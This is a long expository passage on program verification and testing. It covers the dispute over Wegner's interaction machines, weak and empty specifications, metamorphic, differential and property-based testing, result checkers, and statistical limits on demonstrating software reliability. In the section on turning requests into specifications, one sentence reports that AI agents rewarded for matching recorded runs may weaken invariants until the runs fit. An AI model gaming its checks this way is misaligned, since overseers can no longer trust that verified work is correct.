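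The third step is mistaken because proving one requirement does not take a complete theory. A logic that cannot prove every truth about a system may still prove the ones the system's owner cares about. Uncountably many properties have no proof, but only because they cannot be stated. Every specification is a finite text, and there are only countably many finite texts, so nobody can ask for most of these properties.

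The number of streams also does not determine whether a complete method exists. For the turnstile, a model checker can decide every formula of the temporal logic described above, although people can insert coins and push the bar in uncountably many infinite sequences. Arithmetic has only countably many true statements, but by Gödel's theorem no sound set of axioms that a program can list proves them all. In the University of Edinburgh's *Feedback on Wegner Paper*, a commentary for students, an anonymous lecturer makes the related objection that the theory of ordinary algorithms is incomplete too, so incompleteness cannot be what sets interactive systems apart. The lecturer also complains that Wegner never formally defined interactive systems.

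Wegner is more convincing if "incorrect behaviour" is read as anything that a user might reasonably object to, because nobody can prove that a large interactive system is free of that. But the difficulty then lies in the specification, and can also affect a program that reads one input and stops. A program that marks a single essay may be just as hard to specify as one that talks to students all day. Interaction makes the problem worse because it gives the system more ways to surprise people.

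### The dispute about computing power

Most of the critics focused less on Wegner's claim about proofs than on his claim that interaction is more powerful than algorithms. Wegner was comparing interactive systems with the Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. According to the Church–Turing thesis, a Turing machine can compute every function that anyone could compute by following fixed rules. Wegner objected that a Turing machine receives its whole input before it starts, so it cannot represent what computers do when they interact.

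In *Why Church's thesis still holds*, Prasse and Rittgen (1998) compared Wegner's idea of computability with the classical one. They concluded that interaction machines "cannot compute non-recursive functions" (quoted in Ammon, 2009, *Beyond Turing Machines*), which are functions that no Turing machine can compute.

Cockshott and Michaelson (2007), in *Are there new models of computation*, describe a way to turn interaction into ordinary input. If a paper tape records every keystroke a computer receives during its working life, a second, identical computer running the same program and reading that tape will go through the same states and produce the same outputs. They note that engineers have long used this as a test procedure. They also show how to make an ordinary Turing machine keep working. After each answer, it returns to its starting state, keeps what it has written and reads further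 input instead of halting.

Goldin and Wegner had already explained in 2002 why they thought a recording was not good enough. Their example is a car that drives itself home from work using a video camera. If someone replaces the camera with a videotape of the road, the car will usually go wrong, because what it should see next depends on how it has just steered.

Both sides are right, because they answer different questions. A recording of a run is enough to reproduce that run with the same program, but it can't show what a different program would have done, because different outputs would have led to different inputs. Suppose the bank tests a new version of its software on last year's messages, and the new version refuses a withdrawal that the old one allowed. A real customer might then have asked for a smaller amount, but the recording continues as if she had received her money. A proof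 that covers all possible streams avoids this problem, because it also covers the stream that the refused customer would have produced.

In *Computation Beyond Turing Machines* (Computational Complexity, 2003), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow replied to an article by Wegner and Goldin that called for a new foundation for computer science. He agreed that networks and interaction deserve their own models, but pointed out that Turing machines can simulate every model theorists have proposed for them. He also objected to the statement that Gödel had shown that logic cannot model mathematics. Some mathematical statements have no proof, but logic captures everything mathematicians can prove. Wegner later invited him to contribute to a series of articles on the nature of computation. Fortnow recalls in *The Enduring Legacy of the Turing Machine* (Computational Complexity, 2011) that he needed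 no new arguments, because Turing had anticipated the objections.

In *The Toaster-Enhanced Turing Machine*, Scott Aaronson imagines someone who spends a decade attacking the Church–Turing thesis because Turing machines cannot toast bread. The remedy is to connect one to a toaster. He argues that a Turing machine that needs to communicate similarly requires only a communication device, and that theorists have modelled interaction since the beginning of the field.

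Wegner and Goldin replied in 2008 that the Church–Turing thesis concerns only functions, which turn a finite input into a finite output. Driving home is not a function in this sense, so the thesis does not cover it. Martin, Magnaudet and Conversy (2022), in *Modelling interactive computing systems*, think that critics such as Cockshott and Michaelson were defending a thesis that Wegner had no need to deny. They attribute the disagreement to the word "powerful", which can mean that a model computes functions that Turing machines cannot, or that it can describe more of what computers do. In the second sense Wegner had a point, since a list of inputs and final outputs leaves out how an interaction unfolds.

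But Wegner and his co-authors also made the stronger claim. In 2012 Wegner, Eberbach and Burgin, in *Computational Completeness of Interaction Machines and Turing Machines*, gave a proof that interaction machines can recognise any set of finite words. They build an infinite chain of simple devices, one for each word in the set. Each device accepts its own word and passes every other word to the next device. For the set of all programs that never halt, the chain accepts exactly those programs, which no Turing machine can do.

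Someone would still have to choose the devices, which would require a list of all the programs that never halt, and no program can produce that list. Each device is simple and has no access to noncomputable information, as Wegner and colleagues write, but the choice of which devices to include contains that information. Burgin, one of the co-authors, had earlier identified five sources of extra computing power in interactive systems and proved that without them such systems compute only what Turing machines can (Burgin 2007).

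The critics were therefore right about computing power, but this does not settle whether one can prove interactive systems correct. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can verify every program for a Turing machine, so showing that a system is equivalent to a Turing machine does not make it easy to verify. Conversely, the echo machine would be easy to verify even if Wegner were right about its computing power.

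### Which customers and pedestrians to include

The Edinburgh commentary raises an objection more relevant to proofs. Wegner held that algorithms can describe parallel systems but not interactive ones. The lecturer points out that the difference may depend only on what one chooses to model. If two programs exchange messages, a model containing both describes a closed system. If the model contains only one of them, the other becomes its environment, and the same program is interactive. Engineers can make this choice for the bank and its cash machines because they have the text of both programs, but they cannot do the same for the customers.

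Goldin and Wegner's self-driving car has the same problem with pedestrians. Working out every turn of the wheel before leaving would require knowing where each person on the route was going to walk. They argue that anyone who thinks this possible must be a fatalist, who believes that the future is already fixed. They are right that nobody can plan the drive this way, but a proof about the car needs only a condition on what people might do, not a prediction of what they will do.

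For example, suppose engineers model a car that takes half a second to react and then slows down by 8 metres per second every second. From a speed of v metres per second, it stops within

v/2 + v²/16 metres.

At 50 km/h, this is about 19 metres. Suppose every obstacle is at least 20 metres ahead when it enters the lane, and does not move towards the car. If the car always detects these obstacles and brakes, it never drives into them. That holds for infinitely many ways people could step into the road, and nobody has to predict which will happen.

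If a child runs out between parked cars five metres ahead, the assumption is false and the proof no longer applies. The designer can make the car slow down beside parked cars so that the proof needs only a weaker assumption. At 20 km/h the car stops within 4.7 metres, so the proof now covers this case, provided the child does not run towards the car. But no moving car can avoid a person who jumps directly in front of it, so the proof will always need some assumption about pedestrians.

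Whether the assumptions hold on real streets is an empirical question, so Wegner's insistence on observation is justified here. In *The Evolution of Computation*, Wegner (2010) wrote that computer problem solving "must be empirically tested". The engineers have to measure how well the brakes work in the rain, how often the camera misses someone, and how close to a car people step into the road. Even after years of measurement, they may have left out from their assumptions a condition that has always held so far, such as every bridge on the route still standing.

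The list of requirements may also be incomplete. Manna and Pnueli describe a constant concern that a system could meet every requirement on a list and still not come close to what people had in mind. Engineers can use their checklist to notice that they forgot to require the car to eventually get home, but the checklist doesn't cover everything that matters on the way. A car that stops for a plastic bag and stands on a railway crossing for ten minutes has not driven into anything, and it may still get home if no train comes.

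## Incomplete specifications and how to check against them

A proof that the self-driving car meets every requirement on its list doesn't show that the list is missing a requirement about railway crossings. Engineers therefore need ways to check the list itself and to check a system when the list is incomplete.

### What a specification can leave out

Some specifications don't cover every input. The multiplication loop never stops when b is −3, but this doesn't violate its specification, because the precondition excludes negative numbers. This is harmless only if everyone who uses the loop knows and respects the precondition.

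Other specifications leave out part of the environment. Binary search finds a number in a sorted list by looking at the middle entry, discarding the half that cannot contain the number, and repeating. Jon Bentley published a version in 1983 with an argument that it was correct. *(Programs), Proofs and Refutations (and Tests and Mutants)* (Groce, 2024) describes how Joshua Bloch reported a bug in it 23 years later. The program calculates the middle position as (low + high)/2, where low and high are the first and last positions still being searched. This is right in ordinary arithmetic, but a typical whole-number variable holds at most 2,147,483,647. In a list with more than about a billion entries, the sum can exceed this limit and turn into a negative number.

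Sometimes people have not agreed on what they want. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. This could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or removing every number that repeats, which gives 1, 3, 4. Either reading takes only a line or two to formalise, but the request doesn't settle which one to use. A requirement such as "handles suspicious withdrawals sensibly" doesn't even have a fixed list of readings to choose from.

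Sometimes the specification is also exact but nobody knows the right output. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) uses the example of finding the shortest path between two points in a network. Although everyone agrees on what "shortest" means, a tester given a 34-kilometre route on a large road map can easily confirm that its roads exist, but not that there is no shorter route.

### Proofs that succeed against a bad specification

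Suppose a programmer specifies a sorting program by requiring its output r to be in order:

r[i] ≤ r[j] whenever i < j.

*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) points out that a program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this specification. An empty list has no two entries in the wrong order, so the proof takes one line. The programmer forgot to require that the output contain the same entries as the input, each the same number of times. If the specification required the same entries but not the same counts, a program could turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3.

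Experts also overlook such gaps. Lahiri describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the common elements of two lists. The specification requires every element of the result to occur in both lists, and no element to occur twice. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it.

Groce's own specification for binary search looks complete. If the program returns a position, the entry there must equal the number sought (the key). If it returns −1, the key must not have been in the list. The following program meets both conditions for every list with at least one entry:

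```
a[0] := key
return 0
```

One program meant to find a key in a list overwrites the first entry with the key and then reports that it has found the key there. A verifier would accept this program, because the specification doesn't require the list to stay unchanged. Chen and colleagues had warned of this kind of overwriting error.

### How to check a specification

A specification can be too weak and accept incorrect behaviour, or too strict and reject correct behaviour. The technical terms for avoiding these faults are soundness and completeness, but authors use them in opposite ways. Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if it accepts only correct behaviour, while Lahiri calls such a specification complete.

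The oldest check is for people to read the specification, and it finds many errors. According to Amster and colleagues, the vericoding benchmark's team read their own specifications and found about a tenth too weak and another sixth poorly translated from the task. Some of the models' successful proofs on that benchmark may therefore have proved the wrong property.

Reviewers can also try the specification on examples, even before anyone has written the program. They take an input whose right output they know, and then alter the output in ways that make it wrong. For the input 3, 1, 3, a sorting specification should accept only the first of these outputs:

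| Output | "In order" | "In order, with the same entries the same number of times" |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 3 | accepts | accepts |
| 3, 1, 3 | rejects | rejects |
| 1, 3 | accepts | rejects |
| empty list | accepts | rejects |

Lahiri measures a specification's weakness by the share of altered outputs it fails to reject. The result depends on which alterations the reviewers try. If they only shuffle the entries, the condition "in order" rejects every altered output and so appears to have no weakness.

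A related check uses mutants, which a tool creates by making small changes to a working program, such as replacing < with ≤ or deleting a line. The specification should reject mutants that no longer work. If it accepts one, either the specification is too weak or the change was harmless. For example, binary search still works if it rounds the middle position up instead of down, so the specification should accept that mutant.

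Mutants resemble the original program, so they can miss gaps in a specification. Small random changes to binary search are unlikely to produce the two-line program that overwrites the list. In Groce's essay, which is written as a dialogue, a student points out that mutants also don't reveal that the specification ignores the maximum size of a number. Amster and colleagues mention a tool called AlphaVerus that searches more widely by trying to write a trivial program that satisfies the specification, such as one that returns an empty list.

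Finally, a specification may be empty, placing no constraint on the program. If a precondition requires x to be both above and below zero, no input satisfies it, so every program counts as correct. Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Type-checking*, built a specification that accepted every right output in their tests and rejected every wrong one, but its precondition excluded all the inputs the program was supposed to handle. They recommend testing the precondition separately, with inputs it must allow.

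Specifications of reactive systems can be empty in a similar way. "If a request arrives, then eventually the bank answers it" is true of a model in which a mistake prevents any request from arriving. An engineer can detect this by using the model checker to search for a run that contains a request.

### Turning requests into specifications

Language models have become good at proving that programs meet given specifications, but they are less reliable at writing the specifications. In *TLA+-Bench*, Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues (2026) asked models to turn English descriptions into TLA+, a language that describes systems through their states and steps. A model checker then tested whether the results had the required properties. All the models wrote valid TLA+ far more often than correct TLA+. The strongest model was correct 16% of the time, or 26% when it was given the names its specification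 had to use.

Even an incomplete specification can be useful. Lahiri reports that language models wrote conditions on outputs from English descriptions, and that these conditions caught one in eight real bugs in a collection from large Java projects. He uses the term "intent formalization" for the wider task of translating what a user wants into specifications that a machine can check. He argues that this is difficult mainly because only the user can decide whether a specification is right.

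A practical system should then ask the user as little as possible. TiCoder, which Lahiri helped develop, generates several candidate programs from a request and looks for inputs on which their outputs differ. If the request is to find the shared elements of two lists, it may ask whether 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 should give 2, 2. A "no" eliminates all the programs that keep duplicates. In a study with 15 professional developers, using TiCoder raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40% to 84%. TiCoder does not ask about a misunderstanding that all the candidates share, because it doesn't make their outputs differ.

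Amster and colleagues check a finished specification by translating it back into English. One model reads only the formal text and describes what it guarantees. A second model compares this description with the original request. In one example, the request was to remove the front element of a list, but the specification removed the last one. The first model described this accurately because it had not seen the request, which could have biased its description.

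The method was tested on 3,234 pairs of requests and formal texts in four languages. About a third of the pairs contained harmless rewordings, so that a model couldn't succeed only by noticing that a text had been edited. The score was the average of the share of good texts accepted and the share of bad texts rejected. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 80–84% when it compared the request and the formal text directly, and 88–93% with the translation step. For the stronger Gemini 3.7 Flash, translation made hardly any difference once it had a list of harmless rewordings and typical errors. All the texts were short, and a program or a person had inserted most of the errors on purpose.

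Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement*, split a request into individual requirements and write tests for each, so the model can trace a failed test to the part of the specification that needs repair. But an agent trying to pass a check may find a shortcut. *Specula* (2026) warns that agents rewarded for matching recorded runs may weaken the invariants until the runs fit.

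### Five hundred software problems

In *SWE-PROOF*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) studied specifications for real software. They started from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 problems reported in twelve open-source Python projects. Each problem comes with the report, the developers' eventual repair, and hidden tests used to determine whether an AI system's repair counts as a success.

Ma and colleagues used language models to write a formal specification for each repair in three verification languages. They kept a specification only if a verifier accepted a translated version of the developers' repair and rejected the faulty code it replaced. The specification also had to reject most mutants of the repair. Other models then searched for correct programs that the specification rejected and incorrect ones that it accepted. A proof may rely on assumptions about existing functions that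 the repair calls, so the pipeline tested those assumptions by running the real functions on random and hand-picked inputs.

The researchers then gave all 500 problems to Claude Opus 4.8 under different conditions:

| What the model received besides the report | Repairs that passed the hidden tests |
|---|---|
| nothing | 85.0% |
| a verifier, and instructions to write its own specification | 83.8–85.6% |
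| the place in the code that needed the repair | 88.2% |
| a verifier and a correct formal specification | 94.0–96.2% |

The hidden tests were incomplete. For 134 of the 425 repairs that passed in the first condition, almost a third, the auditors found an input on which the model's repair behaved differently from the developers'. (Ma and colleagues report about a quarter because their figure, 26.8%, is a share of all 500 problems.) A difference is not necessarily an error, since a report may allow several behaviours, of which the developers chose one.

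A correct specification helped the model considerably, and not only by showing it where to work. But the models that wrote these specifications had seen the developers' repair and the hidden tests. Ma and colleagues screened the specifications for hints about the code, but part of the benefit may still come from details of the required behaviour that the report left unclear.

Ma and colleagues also tried a specification in structured English. With it, 97.8% of the repairs passed the hidden tests, but only 80.0% also survived the auditors' search for differences. With formal specifications, an average of 94.2% passed both the tests and the verifier. They conclude that only formal specifications close the gap the tests leave. The comparison is not quite fair, because the two groups of repairs faced different checks. A repair can satisfy a formal specification and still differ from the developers'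 repair on a point the specification leaves open.

Writing its own specification did not help the model. When Ma and colleagues had it write specifications as a separate task, only 56% passed an audit. The most common fault, found in 42.5% of the specifications, was covering only part of what the report required. Few excluded legitimate inputs or accepted the old bug.

In one problem, entering the year 1234567821345678 in a web form crashed a server running Django, a toolkit for building websites. The code already caught the error for impossible dates and returned a text such as "2017-0-23". Claude made the same code catch the new error and specified that the function returns a formatted date if the date is valid and a fallback otherwise. The verifier accepted this at the first attempt.

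The developers' repair returns "0-0-0" for a number that is too large, so that the form rejects it. Claude's returned "1234567821345678-1-1" and failed the hidden tests. The crashing version violated Claude's specification, so the specification was not empty. But it treated both errors as the same fallback and did not mention the text, so no proof could have exposed the mistake. In that series of runs, 69 of the 500 attempts ended with a verified program and a repair that failed the tests.

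Test oracles written by language models seem to have the same weakness. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) reviews 83 studies, of which 38 report oracles too weak to detect faults and 11 report oracles that reject correct behaviour. These numbers show how often researchers mention a problem, which may differ from how often it occurs. But a plausible reason for the imbalance is that developers can find an overly strict oracle by running it on a program known to work, whereas a weak oracle produces no failure to investigate.

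### Testing without knowing the answer

In 1982 Elaine Weyuker called a program non-testable if there is no oracle to decide whether its output is right, or if deciding takes too much effort to be practical. Many useful programs fit this definition, because people often write programs to find out something they don't know. Weyuker did not mean that testing them is pointless, and testers have since developed several ways to do it.

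One way is to check how different outputs of the same program relate to each other. Chen and colleagues introduced this as metamorphic testing. *Datamorphic Testing* (2019) gives the example of the sine function, for which

sin x = sin(π − x).

A tester who doesn't know the sine of 1 can still test a sine program by running it on 1 and on π − 1, which have the same sine. If the results differ by more than a small rounding error, at least one of them is wrong.

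If they agree, both may still be wrong in the same way. A program that always returns 0 passes this test, as does one that returns 2 sin x. The tester can add two more relations:

sin(−x) = −sin x

sin² x + sin²(π/2 − x) = 1.

Both of those programs now fail, but a program that mistakenly calculates sin 3x satisfies all three relations for every x. Metamorphic testing therefore misses any error that preserves the chosen relations, however many inputs the tester tries. Comparing the output with one known value would reveal this error, since sin(π/2) should be 1 and the program returns −1.

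On a map without one-way streets, the shortest distance from x to y must equal the shortest distance from y to x. If the reported path goes through v, the shortest distances from x to v and from v to y must add up to the total. Chen and colleagues show a program with a faulty update step that fails both tests on a small network. But a route planner that leaves the same bridge out of every search would pass both.

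The relation itself can also be false. *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper on automatically generated tests, gives an example for YAML, a data file format. The relation was that adding spaces at the end of a file makes no difference. In certain blocks of text, however, the spaces become part of the content, so the test raised false alarms.

With language models, it is often unclear whether a relation should hold. Replacing a word in a film review with a synonym shouldn't change whether a model classifies the review as favourable, unless the synonym has a slightly different meaning. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) reports about 560,000 metamorphic tests on GPT-4, LLaMA 3 and Hermes 2, all now old models. On average, 18% of the tests failed. The researchers examined 937 failures by hand and found that only about 62% were real errors.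 The underlying study, *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025), also found that tests with known answers detect more faults, but metamorphic tests caught 11% of the failures those tests missed.

### Comparing programs and generating inputs

Testers can also use differential testing, which means running two or more independently written programs on the same input and comparing the outputs, as Csmith did with C compilers. A second program written only for comparison can be slow and simple. For example, testers can compare binary search with a program that looks through the whole list from the beginning.

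A disagreement does not show which program is wrong, and sometimes neither is. If the key occurs at positions 4 and 5, the two search programs may return different positions and both be right. Agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems. If both programmers believe that the bank rounds half cents up, but the law forbids this, comparing their programs will not reveal the mistake. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their errors had been independent.

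In property-based testing, the tester writes a general property of the output and a tool generates many inputs to test it on. The property can be a small part of a full specification, such as "the output is in order". Groce checks the two conditions on binary search this way, with random lists of up to 32 numbers.

If the tool picks the key and every number in the list at random from about four billion numbers, the chance that the key is in the list is less than one in 100 million. Nearly every test would then check only that the program reports a missing key correctly. Groce's test therefore often picks the key from the list.

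Property-based testing misses errors that the property doesn't forbid, such as overwriting the list, and errors on inputs that the tool doesn't generate. The test's lists have at most 32 entries, so the middle position stays far below two billion and the test cannot find the bug in Bentley's program. The proof that Groce presents alongside the test has a similar limit, because it covers only lists of up to ten entries.

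### Checking each result

Manuel Blum instead proposed writing a second program that checks individual outputs. This result checker can run every time someone uses the original program, including on inputs nobody tested beforehand. Chen and colleagues explain that a rejection proves the output wrong, but acceptance does not always prove it right. The checker should also run faster than the program it checks.

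Some results are easy to check with certainty. For example, one can check a program's solution to a system of equations by substituting it into the equations. Sorting is harder to check, because although one pass through the output is enough to check its order, making certain that it has the same entries as the input can take as long as sorting them again.

A randomised check is faster. Choose a large prime number p, bigger than any entry, and a random whole number z from 0 to p − 1. Multiply together (z − x) for all entries x of the input, keeping only the remainder after division by p, and do the same for the output. For the list 3, 1, 3, the product is

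(z − 3)(z − 1)(z − 3).

The order of the factors doesn't affect the product, so two lists with the same entries give equal results. If the entries differ, the two products are different polynomials in z. For lists of at most n entries, these polynomials can agree for at most n of the p possible values of z. With a million entries and a prime close to 2⁶¹, the chance of missing an error is less than one in two trillion.

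Rūsiņš Freivalds published a similar check for matrix multiplication in 1977. Suppose a program receives two n × n matrices A and B and returns C as their product. The usual method of multiplying them takes n³ multiplications of numbers. To check C, toss a coin for each of n positions to obtain a random vector r of zeros and ones, and test whether

A(Br) = Cr.

Multiplying a matrix by a vector takes only n² multiplications, so both sides together take at most 3n². If C is right, the two sides are always equal.

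Suppose C is wrong. Then the matrix D = AB − C has some entry d that is not zero, say in row i and column j. The check misses the error only if every entry of Dr is zero. Entry i of Dr has the form

d·rⱼ + s,

where s depends only on the other coin tosses. Whatever s is, the expression cannot be zero both for rⱼ = 0 and for rⱼ = 1, because the two values differ by d. At least one of the two results of that coin toss therefore exposes the error, so the check misses it with a probability of at most ½. After k rounds with new coin tosses each time, the probability is at most 2⁻ᵏ.

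For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The right product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the program returns 51 instead of 50. There are four possible vectors:

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | error missed |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | error missed |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | error found |
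| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | error found |

For matrices with a thousand rows and columns, the usual multiplication takes a billion steps. Twenty rounds of the check take at most 60 million steps and have less than a one-in-a-million chance of missing an error.

This probability depends only on the coin tosses. It holds for every pair of matrices and every wrong answer, so the user needs no assumption about which inputs are typical or how the program fails. But the program must not be able to predict the coin tosses, or it could return a wrong matrix that passes. The check also requires exact arithmetic. If the computer rounds its results, the user has to allow small differences between the two sides, and the check may then miss small errors. The check also can't detect that somebody gave the program the wrong matrices, because it compares C only with the product of the matrices the program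 received.

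## How much confidence sampled runs can give

Freivalds's check has a known chance of error because the user tosses the coins. In ordinary testing, a tester runs a program on some inputs, sees no failure, and wants to know how often it will fail on the inputs still to come. Evidence from a finite number of observed runs is called sampled evidence. It could never show that Dijkstra's multiplier gets every product right, but it can support an upper bound on how often the multiplier fails in ordinary use. The bound is easy to calculate, but its assumptions are hard to satisfy, particularly for open systems.

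### Three divided by n

Suppose each withdrawal from a cash machine fails with the same unknown probability p, independently of the others. The probability that n withdrawals all succeed is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

Now suppose the bank has tested 1,000 withdrawals without a failure. If p were 1%, the machine would have had about one chance in 23,000 of producing this record. If p were 0.3%, it would have had one chance in 20. Any larger p makes the record less likely still, so the bank can rule out values above 0.3% with 95% confidence. For other values of n, one sets (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05. When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e⁻ᵖⁿ, which gives the upper limit

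p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If none of the n tests fails, the upper limit on the probability of failure is 3/n at 95% confidence and 4.6/n at 99%. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) includes the 99% limit in its tables for engineers. If one test fails, the 95% limit rises to about 4.7/n.

The 95% means that a machine whose p is above 3/n has less than one chance in 20 of passing all n tests. It doesn't follow that a machine that passed has a 95% chance of being good. If the bank bought it from a factory that makes almost only bad machines, it is probably a bad one that passed by luck.

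The same rule works for systems that run continuously, with hours in place of tests. After t hours without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 3/t per hour. To show that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers would have to watch it run without a failure for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years.

According to Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, the most commonly quoted requirement of this kind is that civil airliners have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour. This is less extreme than it sounds, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about one chance in ten of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. For a processor in urban trains, the required rate was 10⁻¹² per hour.

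### A million years of testing

At NASA, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that may fail with a probability of only 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour mission. That is one failure in about 10¹⁰ hours, ten times stricter than the airliner requirement. If the system is exactly that good, the expected time until the first failure depends on how many copies the engineers test at once:

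| Copies | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Butler and Finelli thought that costs would rarely allow testing more than ten copies. A test that stops at the first failure is also poor at telling good systems from bad ones. If it has only a 5% chance of rejecting a good system, it has more than an even chance of accepting one ten times worse. Waiting for three failures reduces that chance to about 1%, but takes 342 years with 10,000 copies.

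Faster testing helps some systems. If a safety system has to act only once a month and a simulator can run each test in a tenth of a second, the expected time to the first failure is 16 days. For a flight-control computer that handles ten inputs a second, the expected time at the same testing speed is more than a million years. But a million processors, each running its own simulation, could now do that testing in about 14 months.

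Looking back after 20 years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that cheap computers make very extensive simulated testing feasible. They point out that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the engineers can trust the oracle and the equipment that runs the tests. If the simulator leaves out a kind of turbulence, running it for another million years won't show how the software handles that turbulence.

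### Repairs do not shorten the wait

Testers normally repair each fault they find, so the program improves while they test it. Reliability growth models use the history of failures to estimate how reliable the latest version is. Testers might hope to avoid most of the testing by using such a model to analyze the trend.

Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment to estimate how many repairs a program would need to meet the reliability requirement. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. A line fitted to the logarithms of these figures implies that each repair divides the failure probability by about four. At ten inputs a second for ten hours, the requirement allows one failure in 360 trillion inputs. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 repairs.

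But the testers have to find the 23rd fault before they can repair it. According to the model, it causes a failure about once in 107 trillion inputs, so finding it would take around 340,000 years. For the other five programs in the experiment, finding the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. These estimates also rely on the optimistic assumption that a trend observed over a handful of repairs continues through many more.

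The returns from testing diminish because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the estimated average time between failures was 289 seconds after 6,380 seconds of testing and 1,054 seconds after 74,364 seconds. Almost twelve times as much testing had made the system less than four times as reliable. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, cites large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only once in some 5,000 years of operation.

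A repair can also introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one. Most growth models assume this doesn't happen or averages out. For critical software, Littlewood recommends treating the repaired program as new and counting only the failure-free time since the last repair. The tester then applies the 3/n rule again, with n restarting from zero.

### Even odds of lasting as long again

The 3/n rule ignores whatever the tester knew before the tests began. Littlewood and Strigini preferred Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a prior belief about the failure rate and revises it in light of the evidence. They describe the prior belief with two numbers, a and b, which have roughly the same effect as having already seen a failures in b hours. After t₀ further hours without a failure, the probability that the system will survive another t hours is

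((b + t₀)/(b + t₀ + t))ᵃ.

To represent ignorance, they give every failure rate the same weight, which means setting a = 1 and b = 0. The formula becomes

t₀/(t₀ + t).

For an observer who starts from ignorance, a system that has run for some time without failing has even odds of running that long again without failing. After 1,000 failure-free hours, it has even odds of running for 1,000 more and one chance in ten of running for 9,000 more. To have even odds of a billion failure-free hours, the observer must first watch the system run that long without failing.

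If a system fails λ times an hour on average, it runs for t hours without failing with probability e^(−λt). After t₀ hours without a failure, an observer who started by weighting every λ equally gives each λ the weight t₀·e^(−λt₀). Averaging e^(−λt) with these weights gives the formula t₀/(t₀ + t) for the probability of another t hours without failure. The same weights give a 95% probability that λ is below 3/t₀, so for this observer the Bayesian limit agrees with the 3/n rule.

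Equal weights are a questionable way to represent ignorance, as Littlewood and Strigini admit. Under their interpretation of a and b, equal weights amount to having seen one failure in zero time, which is rather pessimistic. The obvious alternative, setting both a and b to zero, gives no usable prediction when there have been no failures. A different prior would change the odds somewhat, but only a very strong one could close a gap of several powers of ten.

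Littlewood and Strigini give another example of how confident an observer must be before testing. Suppose an observer sees 1,000 hours without a failure and concludes that the system has a 50% chance of surviving a million hours. The formula gives this result with a = 0.11 and b = 837.2. But with those values, the observer must have believed before the test that the chance was already 46%, so the thousand hours of testing raised it by only four percentage points.

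The developers' record gives only weak support for such a strong belief. If an observer initially knew nothing about a development method, and it has since succeeded in all n projects, the probability that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so after ten projects the chance of failure is still 1 in 12. Success here means reaching the required reliability, and for a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ nobody could have confirmed even the first success without an enormous amount of use.

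The guidelines for certifying airliner software set no numerical limit on its failures, because no available method could confirm with enough confidence that the software met one. They called for good development practice instead, which Littlewood and Strigini considered insufficient. Under guidance for Britain's nuclear industry, engineers were never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needs more protection must get it from separate equipment. By the 3/n rule, 30,000 failure-free demands support a claim of at most one failure in 10,000, and testers can often run that many.

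### What the arithmetic takes for granted

The 3/n rule is valid only if the tests are a fair sample of the operational profile, which is the probability distribution of the inputs the system will meet in use. Ladkin and Littlewood describe software that stops doing its normal job when a certain combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. A supplier's operating records usually leave this mode out. If those records show three million runs without a failure, the rule suggests at most one failure in a million. But if a customer's equipment produces the combination once in 10,000 runs, the true failure rate for that customer is a hundred times higher.

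Ladkin and Littlewood conclude that the past and future distributions must be identical, not just similar. This is stricter than a rough estimate requires. If no input is more than twice as common in use as in the tests, the probability of failure in use is at most twice the probability in the tests. The maintenance mode distorts the estimate so badly because it occurs in use but never in the records, so no such limit on the ratio exists.

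The tests must also be independent. Ten thousand withdrawals on a quiet night are weak evidence about the overdraft fault in the original cash machines, because the same light traffic makes all of them safe. Sometimes nobody knows which condition the tests share. In another case that Ladkin and Littlewood report, a developer assured the assessors that a program did not depend on GPS. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly. Any number of earlier tests could have missed this dependence, since GPS signals were presumably available during all of them.

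Systems that remember earlier inputs raise a further problem, because what they do next may depend on anything that has happened since they started. One test of such a system is therefore a whole run from start to shutdown. Ladkin and Littlewood imagine a company that wants to rely on an operating system because it has run for 100 million hours without a certain kind of failure. Suppose the operating system counts hundredths of a second in a variable like the one in Bentley's binary search. The count passes the variable's maximum after 248 days, so if every computer in the records restarted once a week, the 100 million hours contain no evidence about this fault.

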